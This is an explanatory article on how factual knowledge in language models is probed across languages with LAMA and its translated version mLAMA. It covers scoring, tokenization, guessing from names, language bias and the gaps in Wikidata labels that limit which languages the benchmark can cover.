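# Measuring factual knowledge across languages with translated benchmarks

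## How a language model is tested for facts

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. In doing so it also learns facts, or something that works like facts. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" must have stored some link between the two names. Since 2019 researchers have measured this ability by turning database entries into short prompts and counting how often a model completes them correctly. This method is called probing, and it tests what a model has stored without letting it look anything up. Many models now work in dozens of languages, so researchers also test one model on the same facts in each language and compare the scores. Most of the material for these comparisons was first written in English, and researchers adapted it to other languages by translating the sentences and looking up the names. The meaning of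 a low score in Bengali or Japanese therefore depends a good deal on how the English test works.

### From a Wikidata entry to a prompt

The facts usually come from Wikidata, an open knowledge base (a database of entities and the relations between them) that volunteers and bots edit. Wikidata gives every entity and relation a number that is the same in all languages. Andorra is Q228, the Catalan language is Q7026 and the relation "official language" is P37, so the database can record Andorra's official language as Q228, P37, Q7026. Such a statement is called a triple because it has a subject, a relation and an object. "Andorra" and "Catalan" are labels, which Wikidata stores separately for each language, and an entity may have no label in some languages.

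Wikidata holds far more triples than a test needs, many of them about things no model is likely to have read about. For *T-REx* (2018), Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues selected triples that the English Wikipedia states in its text. They ran name-recognition software on the opening summaries of its articles and compared the names in each sentence with a copy of Wikidata. If a triple joined two of the names, the software recorded the sentence as a statement of that triple. This produced 11.1 million matches. Crowd workers checked a sample and judged 88% of it correct. A second method, which takes the article's topic as the subject of every sentence, found about half as many matches, but 97.8% of those checked were correct.

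The sample record on the *T-REx* project page is the triple giving Catalan as Andorra's official language, and it is a weak match. The software linked the triple to the article's first sentence, where "Catalan" only introduces the country's Catalan name, instead of the later sentence that gives the official language. The fact comes from Wikidata, so a bad match does not make it less true. But it does weaken the assumption that a model trained on the article was also trained on a statement of the fact.

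Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned triples of this kind into a test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). They took 41 relations from T-REx, with at most 1,000 facts each, and wrote one English template by hand for each relation. A template is a sentence with two slots, such as "The official language of [X] is [Y]". A program writes the subject's label into [X] and leaves [Y] empty, so the Andorran triple would become "The official language of Andorra is [blank]". LAMA also has smaller parts from other sources, including places and dates of birth, but most later work uses the 34,039 T-REx facts. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, translated the T-REx and birth-and-death facts into 53 languages as mLAMA. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) notes that researchers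 still evaluate models with mLAMA.

### From a prompt to a score

A model reads the sentence with its blank and assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The entry with the highest probability counts as its answer. Petroni and colleagues list some of these rankings for BERT-large, the larger version of a model that Google released in 2018. For "The official language of Mauritius is [blank]", its first choice was "English" (about 55%) and its second was "French" (about 41%). The answer key has "English", so the model scores 1. If the two probabilities had been swapped, it would have scored 0, although its information about Mauritius would have been nearly the same.

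The usual measure is precision at one (P@1), the share of prompts for which the model's first choice is the right answer. For a relation *r* with a set of facts $T_r$ it is

$$P@1(r) = \frac{1}{|T_r|}\sum_{t \in T_r} \mathbf{1}[\hat{o}_t = o_t]$$

where $o_t$ is the object in the key, $\hat{o}_t$ is the model's first choice, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Researchers then average over relations, so that each relation weighs the same however many facts it has. BERT-large reached 74.5% on LAMA's two one-to-one relations (such as "capital of"), 34.2% on the 23 relations in which many subjects share an object, and 24.3% on the 16 in which a subject can have several objects. The overall figure is (2 × 74.5 + 23 × 34.2 + 16 × 24.3) / 41, or 32.3%. The two one-to-one relations hold under 3% of the facts and carry nearly 5% of the weight. In a second language some facts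 drop out for want of a name, which changes $T_r$, and for that reason Kassner and colleagues divide a language's P@1 by the model's English P@1 on the same facts.

The score of 32.3% is close to the 33.8% achieved by a conventional system that extracts triples from text, although that system was given the sentences containing the facts and generous help in matching names. A rule that always gives the most frequent object for each relation, without reading any text, scored 22.0%. Petroni and colleagues define a model as knowing a fact if it fills in the blank correctly. They regard the score as a lower bound because different wording might have produced more correct answers.

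### Tokens and the one-token rule

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, explain byte-pair encoding, the most common way to build this vocabulary. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. On the string "she shakes shoes", the first merge joins "s" and "h", the next attaches the space before "sh", and a later one joins "e" and "s". When it is run on billions of words, common strings become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. Since most training text is in English and a few other large languages, those languages get most of the long tokens.

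Churchill and Skiena counted tokens in 997 English sentences and their human translations. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 needed 4.8 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and 5.9 times as many for Bengali. GPT-4o's newer and larger vocabulary brought both ratios below 1.8, about the level that the tokenizer of mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, had already reached in 2018. These ratios are averages over whole sentences. The number of tokens in a single name can differ even between two well-resourced languages. For example, mBERT's tokenizer keeps "Hamburg" as one token but splits the French "Hambourg" into "Ham" and "bourg".

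LAMA keeps only facts whose object is a single token. Petroni and colleagues chose this rule because a model that produces several tokens needs extra settings, such as how many candidates to keep and how to compare long answers with short ones, and these settings would make it harder to isolate what they wanted to measure. They also let every model choose only from the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their models shared. The single-token rule excludes many facts even in English. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) checked a list of 194 country names based on United Nations membership and found that one version of BERT splits 32% of them, including "Togo", into several tokens, while the related model RoBERTa splits 88%. The remaining facts are also easier than average because, as Kalo and Fichtel (2022) point out in *KAMEL*, one-token answers are frequent words, so the answers to geographical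 questions tend to be countries and well-known cities.

In translation the rule would delete different facts in each language. Kassner and colleagues therefore give the model as many blanks as the answer has tokens and average the log-probabilities of the pieces:

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log p(m_i = e_i \mid t_l)$$

Here *e* is an answer of *l* tokens, $t_l$ is the template with *l* blanks, and $m_i$ is the *i*-th blank. The choice is also limited to answers of the right kind, such as cities for a place of birth.

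### Filling a blank and continuing a text

BERT and mBERT learn by guessing words hidden in a sentence. They can use the words on both sides, so the blank can be anywhere. GPT models and today's chat systems learn to continue a text, and each prediction depends only on what comes before it. One of LAMA's prompts is "Patrick Oboya plays in [blank] position", with the answer "midfielder". A text-continuing model would have to fill the blank from "Patrick Oboya plays in" alone, and could sensibly give the name of a club or a country.

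The simplest remedy is to use only templates that end in the blank. LAMA's makers did this for models that only continue text, according to *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020), and *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) did it in eleven languages. It works much less well in Japanese, where the verb normally comes last. EuroLLM, which continues text, got 2,332 facts right in English and 42 in Japanese. mT5, which can fill a blank anywhere in the template, got 1,543 and 358. The two models have different training data, so the comparison proves little by itself, but mT5's much smaller gap is probably due partly to the shape of the prompt.

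Other researchers rewrite the template as a question. The *lama* dataset from BigScience, the research collaboration that built the open multilingual model BLOOM, is a version of LAMA that pairs "[X] was founded in [Y]" with "Where was [X] founded?". *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:" for KLAR, a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages that several later studies have used. In a third approach, Wiland and colleagues write out one full sentence per candidate answer and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer. In their example, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" gets a log-likelihood of −6.2 and the same sentence with Thimphu gets −8.4, so Kampala counts as the model's answer. The method works with both kinds of model and with answers of any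 length, but it needs a list of candidates.

Free-text answers also need a different marking method. Some studies check only the first token, which can let wrong answers pass. Wang and colleagues asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on. BLOOM answered "South America" instead of "Antarctica", but the two names begin with the same token in Chinese, so a first-token check would have marked the answer correct. Newer studies compare more of the answer. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives each model three solved examples, lets it write up to ten tokens and accepts the output if it starts with the expected name. For the strongest systems, many researchers now use sets of short questions, such as the 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). Models answer these without tools, and a second model grades the answers.

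### Knowing and guessing

A model can give a right answer without having stored the fact. For example, Kassner and colleagues note that it is easy to guess that a person with an Italian-sounding name was born in Italy. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) had already shown in *E-BERT* that BERT guesses people's native languages from their names in this way. It correctly gave French for the French actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor.

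The researchers then measured how much of the score guesses based on the spelling of names might explain. They first deleted every fact whose answer appears in the subject's name, as "Apple" does in "Apple Watch". This removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. Next they asked BERT which language, city or country it linked with each part of a person's name, and deleted the fact if the right answer was among its top three. The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% on the full set to 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. They also tested a variant of BERT that received a vector representing the person or thing instead of the spelled-out name. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, which is good evidence that much of the original model's score depended on spelling. However, the second filter can also delete facts the model had learned, such as one about Jean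 Marais, because they could be guessed from the name.

Lopsided answers help a guesser too. In LAMA's continent relation, Wiland and colleagues found, the answer is "Antarctica" for 72% of the subjects, many of them small islands that few texts outside an encyclopedia mention. When Kalo and Fichtel built a harder English test, with longer and rarer answers, the best of their models dropped from 52.9% on LAMA to 17.6%. (Both figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives.)

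A translated benchmark still includes facts that a model could guess from a name. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) lists such facts in mLAMA for many languages, including Welsh, Basque and Cebuano. The name may be a weaker clue in some languages than in others. "Ceccaldi" looks Italian in Latin letters but perhaps less so in Japanese script, in which case guessing would raise the English score more than the Japanese one.

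### Why a score can fall in a second language

A model may name Catalan as Andorra's official language when prompted in English but answer wrongly in Bengali. It may not have learned the fact in a form it can use in Bengali. Its Bengali training text may never have mentioned it, and knowledge learned in one language transfers only partly to another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites several studies that found this transfer to be shallow.

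A model may also have learned a fact but answer wrongly because of a name. It may not recognise "Andorra" in Bengali script, or may fail to produce the Bengali word for Catalan. Wang and colleagues looked inside Llama 2, a text-continuing model from Meta, while it answered a Chinese question about Canada's capital. Its middle layers pointed to "Ottawa" in English, but its answer in Chinese was "Toronto".

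The prompt can also cause errors. A template has fixed wording, but in many languages the words around a name change to suit it. Kassner and colleagues give the example of the French word for "in", which changes with the country, as in "à Chypre", "au Mexique" and "en Inde". Whichever form the template uses will be wrong for some countries, and a model that has learned good French may choose a country that fits the grammar over the factually correct one.

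Sometimes a model's correct answer is marked wrong because the answer key doesn't list it. Wiland and colleagues give an English example from LAMA, where the key for "Germany shares a border with [blank]" has "Poland", and "Denmark" counts as an error. Petroni and colleagues describe a filter that removes other valid answers from the ranking, but only those listed in their data. A second language adds spellings, word endings and transliterations that the key may lack. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) marked the same answers by exact match and with an AI judge. The judge generally gave higher scores, and the differences were more noticeable in languages such as Bengali, Swahili, Icelandic and Japanese. The judge in *MSQA* (2026), a set of questions written in many languages, is told to accept aliases, spelling variants and transliterations.

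Finally, the facts tested may suit some parts of the world better than others. T-REx contains only facts mentioned in English Wikipedia abstracts, so it over-represents Western people and places. Arabic or Swahili text is less likely to mention many of them, so a model could do badly on these facts in Arabic and still answer many questions about Cairo correctly.

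## How mLAMA translated a factual benchmark into 53 languages

Kassner and colleagues built mLAMA to test mBERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The benchmark has prompts in 53 of those languages. Volunteers had filled in existing multilingual databases language by language, so the databases hold different facts in different languages. Translating one English benchmark would keep the facts the same, so a difference between scores in two languages could reflect a difference in the model. However, where translations were missing, the researchers had to drop individual facts or whole languages.

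### Sentences from Google Translate, names from two databases

The researchers used Google Translate to translate English sentence templates such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]". They checked that every translation contained [X] and [Y] exactly once and corrected those that didn't. The 43 relations and 53 languages gave 2,279 templates, few enough to check this way. This check can't catch wrong words. For example, the data includes the German sentence "Mai Jones funktioniert für British Broadcasting Corporation", though German speakers use that verb for machines. Native speakers reviewed the templates only in German, Hindi and Japanese.

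The researchers looked up each subject and object in Wikidata and Google Knowledge Graph, Google's database of entities, and used the names listed for each language. mLAMA includes a fact in Bengali, for example, only if its subject and object both have Bengali names.

The *mLAMA* page on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data, shows a sample record in Afrikaans. The subject is Q191954, "President van Frankryk", the object is Q142, "Frankryk", and the template means "[X] is a legal term in [Y]". The filled-in sentence means that "President of France" is a legal term in France. As with "Apple Watch", the subject's name contains the answer, so this weakness of the English test remains in Afrikaans. But the record also keeps the Wikidata numbers, which researchers can use to find the same fact in all the other languages that have it.

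### From 104 languages to 53

LAMA has 39,567 facts in its T-REx part (34,039) and its birth-and-death part, Google-RE (5,528). Kassner and colleagues found 37,498 of these in English, which leaves 2,069 missing. Most of the missing facts are probably dates of birth, which the researchers seem to have left out because a date is not an entity with a name to look up. *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), lists 33,981 English facts in the T-REx part, so only 58 went missing there. The other 2,011 must come from Google-RE. The script that loads the data, Hugging Face's *The mLAMA Dataset*, reads Google-RE files for places of birth and death but none for dates of birth.

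In the other languages, the losses do come from translation. Google Translate handled 77 of mBERT's 104 languages, so 27 got no templates. Kassner and colleagues then kept only the 53 languages with coverage above 20%. Coverage averaged 34% before this cut and 43% after it. If the 34% is an average over all 77 languages, the 24 that were dropped must have averaged about 14%, since (77 × 34 − 53 × 43) / 24 is 14.1. That would still be some 5,300 facts per language, about twice as many as KLAR has. Kassner and colleagues give no reason for the 20% threshold, and test size can hardly be the reason. A low-coverage language might have names only for the best-known things, which would make its score hard to interpret, but this problem also applies to languages above 20%. Thai, for example, was kept with 8,327 T-REx facts, 25% of the English number.

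The published dataset has 843,143 entries, or about 15,900 per language. The 53 languages listed on its page include Latin, Welsh, Irish, Basque and Cebuano, a Philippine language whose Wikipedia consists mostly of machine-translated articles. Swahili, Hausa, Telugu, Marathi, Punjabi and Javanese are missing, although each has tens of millions of speakers. Kazakh, Mongolian and Norwegian are also missing. Kassner and colleagues don't report the step at which each language dropped out. The big South Asian languages were probably among the 24 that had too few names. Norwegian's absence is harder to explain, because Danish and Swedish are included. Wikidata files Norwegian under separate codes for its two written standards, and a code mismatch could have removed it, but that is a guess.

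The machine translation step of this pipeline would certainly reach more languages today. Google added 110 languages to its service at once in 2024, and Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, puts the total at almost 250. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) covers 1,600, including Kazakh. These totals don't measure translation quality, but the templates were always the smaller job. There are only 43, all short, and one bilingual person could write a set in a day or two. The main obstacle now is names, because each language needs thousands of them and volunteers and companies have filled in their databases very unevenly. Software that translates a sentence well may still get the usual Telugu spelling of a Belgian footballer's name wrong.

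### Choosing from a list of answers

Kassner and colleagues found that English BERT filled the blank in "[X] was born in [Y]" with cities, while mBERT filled it with years. Both are grammatical, but only a city can match the answer key, so mBERT would score zero on the whole relation even if it had learned people's birthplaces. A translated template makes this more likely, because a slightly odd sentence is a weaker cue to the type of answer expected.

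Typed querying removes the problem. For each relation *r*, the researchers collected every object that occurs in the benchmark's facts for that relation. The model has to choose from this set, $C_r$:

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{c \in C_r} \text{score}(c)$$

Candidates differ in length, so if the longest has five tokens, the program runs the template with one, two, three, four and five blanks. It then takes each candidate's average log-probability from the version with the matching number of blanks.

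In an invented example, the French candidates are "Paris", one token with a log-probability of −1.4, and "Hambourg", with "Ham" at −1.9 and "bourg" at −0.5. Adding the two log-probabilities gives "Hambourg" −2.4, so "Paris" wins, but averaging them gives −1.2, so "Hambourg" wins. Adding penalises names with more tokens. Averaging avoids that, but it can favour a name with one very predictable token. Neither method solves the problem that mBERT fills all the blanks at once, so it has to predict "bourg" without "Ham" as context.

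Typed querying raised scores for both short and long answers. For answers of more than one token, the mean P@1 across languages was 0.03 when the model could write anything and 0.17 when it chose from the list. Part of this gain comes from the list itself, because picking Lyon from a list of cities is easier than producing "Lyon" unprompted. Typed scores therefore measure how well a model chooses among the answers it is given.

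### Relative P@1

For a language $\ell$, the ratio with which Kassner and colleagues allow for unequal coverage is

$$\text{relative P@1}(\ell) = \frac{P@1_{\ell}(T_\ell)}{P@1_{\text{en}}(T_\ell)}$$

Here $T_\ell$ is the set of facts that have names in language $\ell$. A value of 0.5 for Finnish means that mBERT scores half as high in Finnish as in English on the facts available in Finnish.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 facts, 200 of them famous and 800 obscure. In English, a model gets 160 famous and 160 obscure facts right. Language A has the names needed for all 1,000 facts, and the model gets 120 famous and 120 obscure facts right. Language B has the names needed for only the 200 famous facts, and the model gets 100 of those right.

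| Invented figures | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with names | 1,000 | 200 |
| Right answers in the language | 240 (24%) | 100 (50%) |
| Right answers in English, same facts | 320 (32%) | 160 (80%) |
| Relative P@1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The model's plain P@1 is twice as high in B as in A only because B's facts are easy. The English score on those facts is also high, so dividing each language's P@1 by the English score on the same facts correctly puts A ahead.

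Dividing by the English score doesn't correct for the 800 facts missing from B. If the model would have got all of them wrong in B, its ratio over the full benchmark would be 100/320, or 0.31. If it would have got 120 right, as in A, the ratio would be 220/320, or 0.69. We can't test this, because we can't write a question about an entity without its name. The lower figure seems more likely. An entity without a name in Wikidata probably also appears less often in that language's books and web pages, so the model had less chance to learn about it. If so, relative P@1 overstates performance in languages with low coverage. It also can't be computed for the 51 languages that mLAMA leaves out, in which the model is likely to be weaker. Because the ratio is relative to English, it also inherits any preference the English benchmark has for Western facts.

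### Whether a short list makes a language easier

Typed querying could distort the comparison in another way. A candidate without a Thai name can't appear on the Thai list, so a language with few names may have fewer wrong answers to choose from. Kassner and colleagues define the list as the objects of all facts in a relation. They don't explain whether mBERT's English score for the Thai comparison uses the full English list or one cut down to match the Thai list. If it uses the full list, the English score would be a little low and the Thai ratio a little high.

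Figures from Dufter and colleagues help to judge the size of the effect. They used the T-REx part of mLAMA in ten languages. The English lists have 151 candidates on average. Their baseline, as in LAMA, always gives the most common answer. They also tested static word vectors, an older technique that represents each word as one fixed list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. For each fact, they picked the candidate whose vector was nearest to the subject's. The table below shows P@1 in per cent for nine of the ten languages, with the largest vocabulary they tried for the vectors.

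| Language | T-REx facts (share of English) | Commonest answer | mBERT | Static vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33,981 (100%) | 22.0 | 36.3 | 41.2 |
| German | 29,354 (86%) | 22.3 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| Spanish | 28,169 (83%) | 21.6 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| Japanese | 22,920 (67%) | 21.3 | 15.1 | 27.0 |
| Arabic | 17,129 (50%) | 21.9 | 17.2 | 31.7 |
| Hebrew | 14,769 (43%) | 22.9 | 17.5 | 33.7 |
| Korean | 14,217 (42%) | 21.7 | 18.9 | 31.5 |
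| Turkish | 13,993 (41%) | 23.5 | 33.8 | 36.1 |
| Thai | 8,327 (25%) | 23.7 | 13.5 | 31.8 |

The baseline scores about one point more, on average, in the four languages with the lowest coverage than in the other five. It scores 1.7 points more in Thai, which has a quarter of the facts, than in English. So the answers are slightly more concentrated where coverage is low, but not by enough to matter much. The facts that remain in those languages are also no easier to guess from a name. The *E-BERT* filters, which remove guessable facts, delete 20% of the set in English and 15% in Thai. The baseline doesn't directly measure the effect of the list's length, and a model that has partly learned an answer may gain more from a short list than a fixed rule does. Still, this error favours the low-coverage languages, most of which did badly anyway, so correcting it would widen the gaps.

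The table also shows that mBERT's typed scores were lower than those of the rule that reads nothing in Japanese, Arabic, Hebrew, Korean, Thai and Finnish (20.6% against 21.3% in Finnish). Relative P@1 hides this. Dividing mBERT's Thai score by its English one gives roughly 0.4 (the two scores cover different facts, so the comparison is rough), which could be misread as mBERT having two fifths as much factual knowledge in Thai as in English. A rule that uses no information about the subjects would have got a ratio of about 0.65.

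The program that used static vectors never received the template, so it had no information about which relation to complete. For an organisation of which the United States is a member, it chose the American broadcaster PBS, while the answer key listed NATO. It still beat both BERT (39.6%) and mBERT in English, because the candidate list contained only answers of the right type and the nearest candidate was often correct. For example, it linked Steve Jobs to Apple, while BERT answered Microsoft. Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may also pick the item of the right type with the strongest association, without having stored the relation.

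The Thai result is the most informative for comparing languages. The vectors reached 31.8% after training on Thai Wikipedia alone, while mBERT, whose training text also included Thai Wikipedia, got 13.5%. The Thai articles evidently contain enough information to connect many of these names, but mBERT recovered far fewer of the connections. One likely reason is that mBERT's vocabulary of 110,000 tokens has to cover 104 languages, so it breaks most Thai names into pieces. When Dufter and colleagues cut the vectors' own vocabulary to the smallest size they tried, the Thai score dropped to 21.3%.

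### What mBERT scored

In the original 2021 results, relative P@1 ranged from about 0.2 to almost 1. It was at least 0.6 in 21 languages, which Kassner and colleagues call reasonable performance, and below 0.6 in the other 32. The 21 include English, whose value is 1 by definition. These figures describe a model from 2018, not current systems. Later work followed the same pattern, testing one model on the same facts in different languages and finding that its score falls as the prompts move away from English.

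More text in a language doesn't reliably bring a higher score. Kassner and colleagues plotted P@1 against the number of Wikipedia articles in each language and saw no clear trend. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, which ran mBERT on mLAMA without the answer lists, tried five measures of Wikipedia's size and found moderate correlations with P@1, from 0.43 to 0.51, with the size of the article summaries correlating most strongly. Some languages fall far outside this pattern. Afrikaans, with a small Wikipedia, scored 12.1%, while Japanese, with one of the largest, scored 1.3%. Each language was tested on its own set of facts, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but a gap that large needs an explanation other than the amount of text.

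### The pull towards Italy

Kassner and colleagues also counted mBERT's answers, right or wrong, to prompts about the same facts in four languages. For "[X] was created in [Y]", the most common answer was Italy for the Italian prompts (167 times), Germany for the German ones (217) and the Netherlands for the Dutch ones (172). For the English prompts it was Japan (170), so mBERT doesn't always favour a country where people speak the language of the prompt.

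The effect goes beyond countries. To complete "[X] has the position of [Y]", mBERT wrote "bishop" 468 times in English, "mayor" 400 times in Dutch, "pastor" 289 times in Italian and "economist", which isn't a position, 261 times in German. When asked which instrument a musician plays, it mostly answered piano in Dutch and guitar in English and German. Other relations varied little between languages. In all four, Microsoft was the most common answer for the developer of software and FIFA for the organisation someone belongs to, each with similar counts. The prompting language may have less influence on names that look the same and dominate their category in every language. *DLAMA* (2023) describes the same pattern in other models, which overproduce one answer per prompting language regardless of the subject.

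This kind of language bias reflects guessing as much as knowledge. Italian text presumably mentions Italy more often than any other country, so if a model hasn't learned where a cheese comes from, "Italy" is a reasonable guess when the question is in Italian. That guess will be right fairly often, because people write more about local things in their own language. But on a benchmark that tests the same facts in every language, such guessing produces different errors in different languages.

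Kassner and colleagues put each question to mBERT in all the available languages and took the most common answer. This pooled answer scored 41.1% on LAMA, against 35.0% for mBERT in English and 38.5% for the English-only BERT. On the subset without easily guessed names, pooling reached 32.1%, against 25.7% and 29.0%. Pooling might help if, for example, mBERT has learned in six languages that soppressata is Italian but has learned nothing about it in ten others. If it guesses a different local country in each of those ten, Italy still wins with six votes. Kassner and colleagues attribute part of the gain to this reduced bias toward local answers.

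Pooling takes dozens of prompts per answer. It also works less well for obscure facts, because few languages have names for them, which leaves few answers to pool. But its six-point gain over English shows that English prompts alone retrieve less than mBERT has stored, so the English score used as the baseline for relative P@1 is an underestimate.

### Whether mBERT stores Paris once or many times

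Kassner and colleagues concluded from the spread of scores that mBERT "has no common representation for, say, 'Paris' across languages". They reasoned that if the model held one internal entry for Paris and reached it from every language, it would answer equally well in all of them, which it doesn't.

The scores don't fully support this conclusion. A model might hold a single entry for Paris and still fail on the Japanese names in the prompt or the answer. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* found that languages whose answers were longer in tokens tended to score lower. For mBERT, the correlation was −0.81, far stronger than any correlation with the amount of text. On single-token answers, Japanese and Italian both scored 15.3%. Only 126 Japanese answers were that short, compared with 1,675 in Italian, so the two sets are very different and the match could partly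 be luck. But it fits the idea that mBERT often fails to produce the name when it has no list of answers to choose from.

The bias towards local answers also doesn't show whether a model stores facts separately for each language or in one shared stock. A model with one shared entry per entity could still lean towards Italy in Italian prompts whenever it hadn't learned the fact. Pooling doesn't settle the question either, because it would help if each language had its own stock of facts, and also if the model reached one shared stock unreliably from each language.

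The same study of mBERT looked for better evidence in the model's neurons, the small units that make up the network. For each fact that mBERT got right, the researchers found the 50 neurons in each language whose values were furthest from their average for other facts of the same relation. They compared these sets between languages with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The average between two languages was 0.24, which means that about 19 of the 50 neurons were the same. Chance would produce almost no overlap, because the model has thousands of neurons.

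The overlap varied a good deal around the average. When mBERT answered where William Pitt the Younger had worked, the active neurons were similar in English and German, and similar in Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other. English and Chinese had slightly less overlap than average, at 0.21, but they shared a pattern for certain facts, often ones with a token in common, such as products that Google developed. The overlap did not follow region or language family in any simple way. So mBERT shares representations of some facts across some languages and has separate ones for others.

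This result comes only from facts that mBERT got right, in the 30 languages where it did best, which is where shared storage is most likely to show up. The share could be much lower in Thai or Japanese. Neurons that respond alike also aren't necessarily where a fact is stored. However, mBERT's behaviour gives some evidence that facts carry over between languages. In Albanian, Slovenian and Galician, it got a few facts right although the subject and object never occurred together in that language's Wikipedia and the answer couldn't be guessed from the name. It must have learned these through another language, or from a passage that the search for exact names missed. Kassner and colleagues' more cautious conclusion, that mBERT does not store entity knowledge "in a language-independent way", is better supported than their sentence about Paris.

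### Kazakh and Mongolian in 2026

Relative P@1 can't be computed for the languages that mLAMA left out, but other tests now cover some of them. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) compared English with two of these languages, Kazakh and Mongolian, which have about 19 million and 6 million speakers. Translating names was not an obstacle, because Beibitkhan wrote 50 questions by hand and people translated them. The questions covered general facts, reasoning, technical matters, Kazakh culture and Mongolian culture, with ten on each. Eight models answered the questions, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used an answer sheet to grade each answer from 0 to 2 for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

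The average score was 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian. The scores for accuracy alone were 78.5%, 65.5% and 62.7%. Dividing each language's accuracy by the English accuracy, as in relative P@1, gives 0.83 for Kazakh and 0.80 for Mongolian, which would have put both comfortably in mBERT's better group. This comparison is only rough because the two tests are very different. Only a fifth of the questions behind these scores cover plain general facts, and Beibitkhan doesn't give separate scores for them.

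Aya Expanse, which its developers built for many languages, accounts for much of the average gap. It scored 82.3% in English, 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian. It often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language, and the grading rules give such answers zero for fluency. The other seven models average 91.9% in English, 85.6% in Kazakh and 83.9% in Mongolian, so leaving out Aya shrinks the gap with English from 13.8 points to about 6 for Kazakh and from 16.7 to about 8 for Mongolian. The five models that Beibitkhan classes as trained mainly on English did best, averaging 88.2% in Kazakh and 87.3% in Mongolian. The two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 79.2% in Kazakh and 75.3% in Mongolian.

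Beibitkhan also had the models translate each question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. This should help if a model has learned a fact but can't retrieve it from a Kazakh question. It raised the two Chinese models' scores by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, but lowered the scores of the five models trained mainly on English by about a point. The Chinese models' scores are based on 100 answers per language, so the 2.2-point gain could easily be chance, and the 4.3-point gain is not much more reliable. Beibitkhan suggests that the larger models may already do something similar internally, in which case the explicit steps only add chances for error.

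## Why Wikidata and commercial knowledge graphs lack names for many entities

mLAMA leaves out some facts and whole languages because Wikidata and Google Knowledge Graph are missing names for many entities. These gaps come from how the two knowledge graphs store names and who supplies them.

### How an entity gets a label

Wikidata stores names separately from facts, so an editor who records a new fact, such as Andorra's official language, records it for every language at once but adds no names. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) defines the label as a partial function of an entity and a language, so an entity has at most one label in each language. It can also have any number of aliases, or alternative names.

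Volunteers type some Wikidata labels by hand. Bots (programs that edit automatically) add others in bulk, often by copying the title of a Wikipedia article in that language. If the Telugu Wikipedia has an article on a Belgian footballer, its title can become the footballer's Telugu label. Someone first has to connect the article to the right Wikidata number, though. At the end of 2023, more than 1,800 articles in the Kurdish Wikipedia had not yet been connected.

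Wikidata therefore inherits the gaps in Wikipedia. According to figures cited in *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2023), English is the primary language of 52% of Wikipedia's editors and German of another 18%. Editors also work more on some subjects than on others. Nwachukwu and colleagues compared Wikidata's entries for oil paintings and found that 48% of the entries for Brazilian paintings were stubs, while none of those for French paintings were.

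A label is also limited to one fixed string. Gillis-Webber and Keet (2022), in *A Review of Multilingualism in and for Ontologies*, note that words in isiXhosa, a language of South Africa, take affixes that depend on the rest of the sentence, so a single label can't cover every form. Some words also have no exact counterpart in another language. French, for example, has two words, *fleuve* and *rivière*, for what English calls a river.

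### Why a fact needs two names

A fact needs names for both its subject and its object, so two moderate gaps can combine into a large one. For example, if 80% of a benchmark's facts have a named subject, 80% have a named object and the gaps are independent, 64% of the facts have both names. These percentages are invented, and the true figure depends on how often the same facts lack both names.

| Facts with a named subject | Facts with a named object | Usable if gaps are independent | Lowest and highest possible |
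|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 60–80% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 40–50% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0–50% |
| 30% | 60% | 18% | 0–30% |

In the last row, neither gap alone looks large enough to exclude the language, but together they would put it below the 20% coverage that Kassner and colleagues required. Real gaps probably overlap somewhat, because a little-known village tends to lie in a little-known district, so actual coverage would be higher than the figure that assumes the gaps are independent.

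Missing names also affect subjects and objects differently. In LAMA, many subjects share an object, such as a country or a language. These shared objects are mostly well known and usually have names, but if one lacks a name, every fact that ends in it is lost. Subjects are mostly people, places and works that occur in only a few facts each, so a missing subject removes only a few facts, but far more subjects than objects are missing. The BMLAMA benchmark also discards facts that lack a name in any one of its languages.

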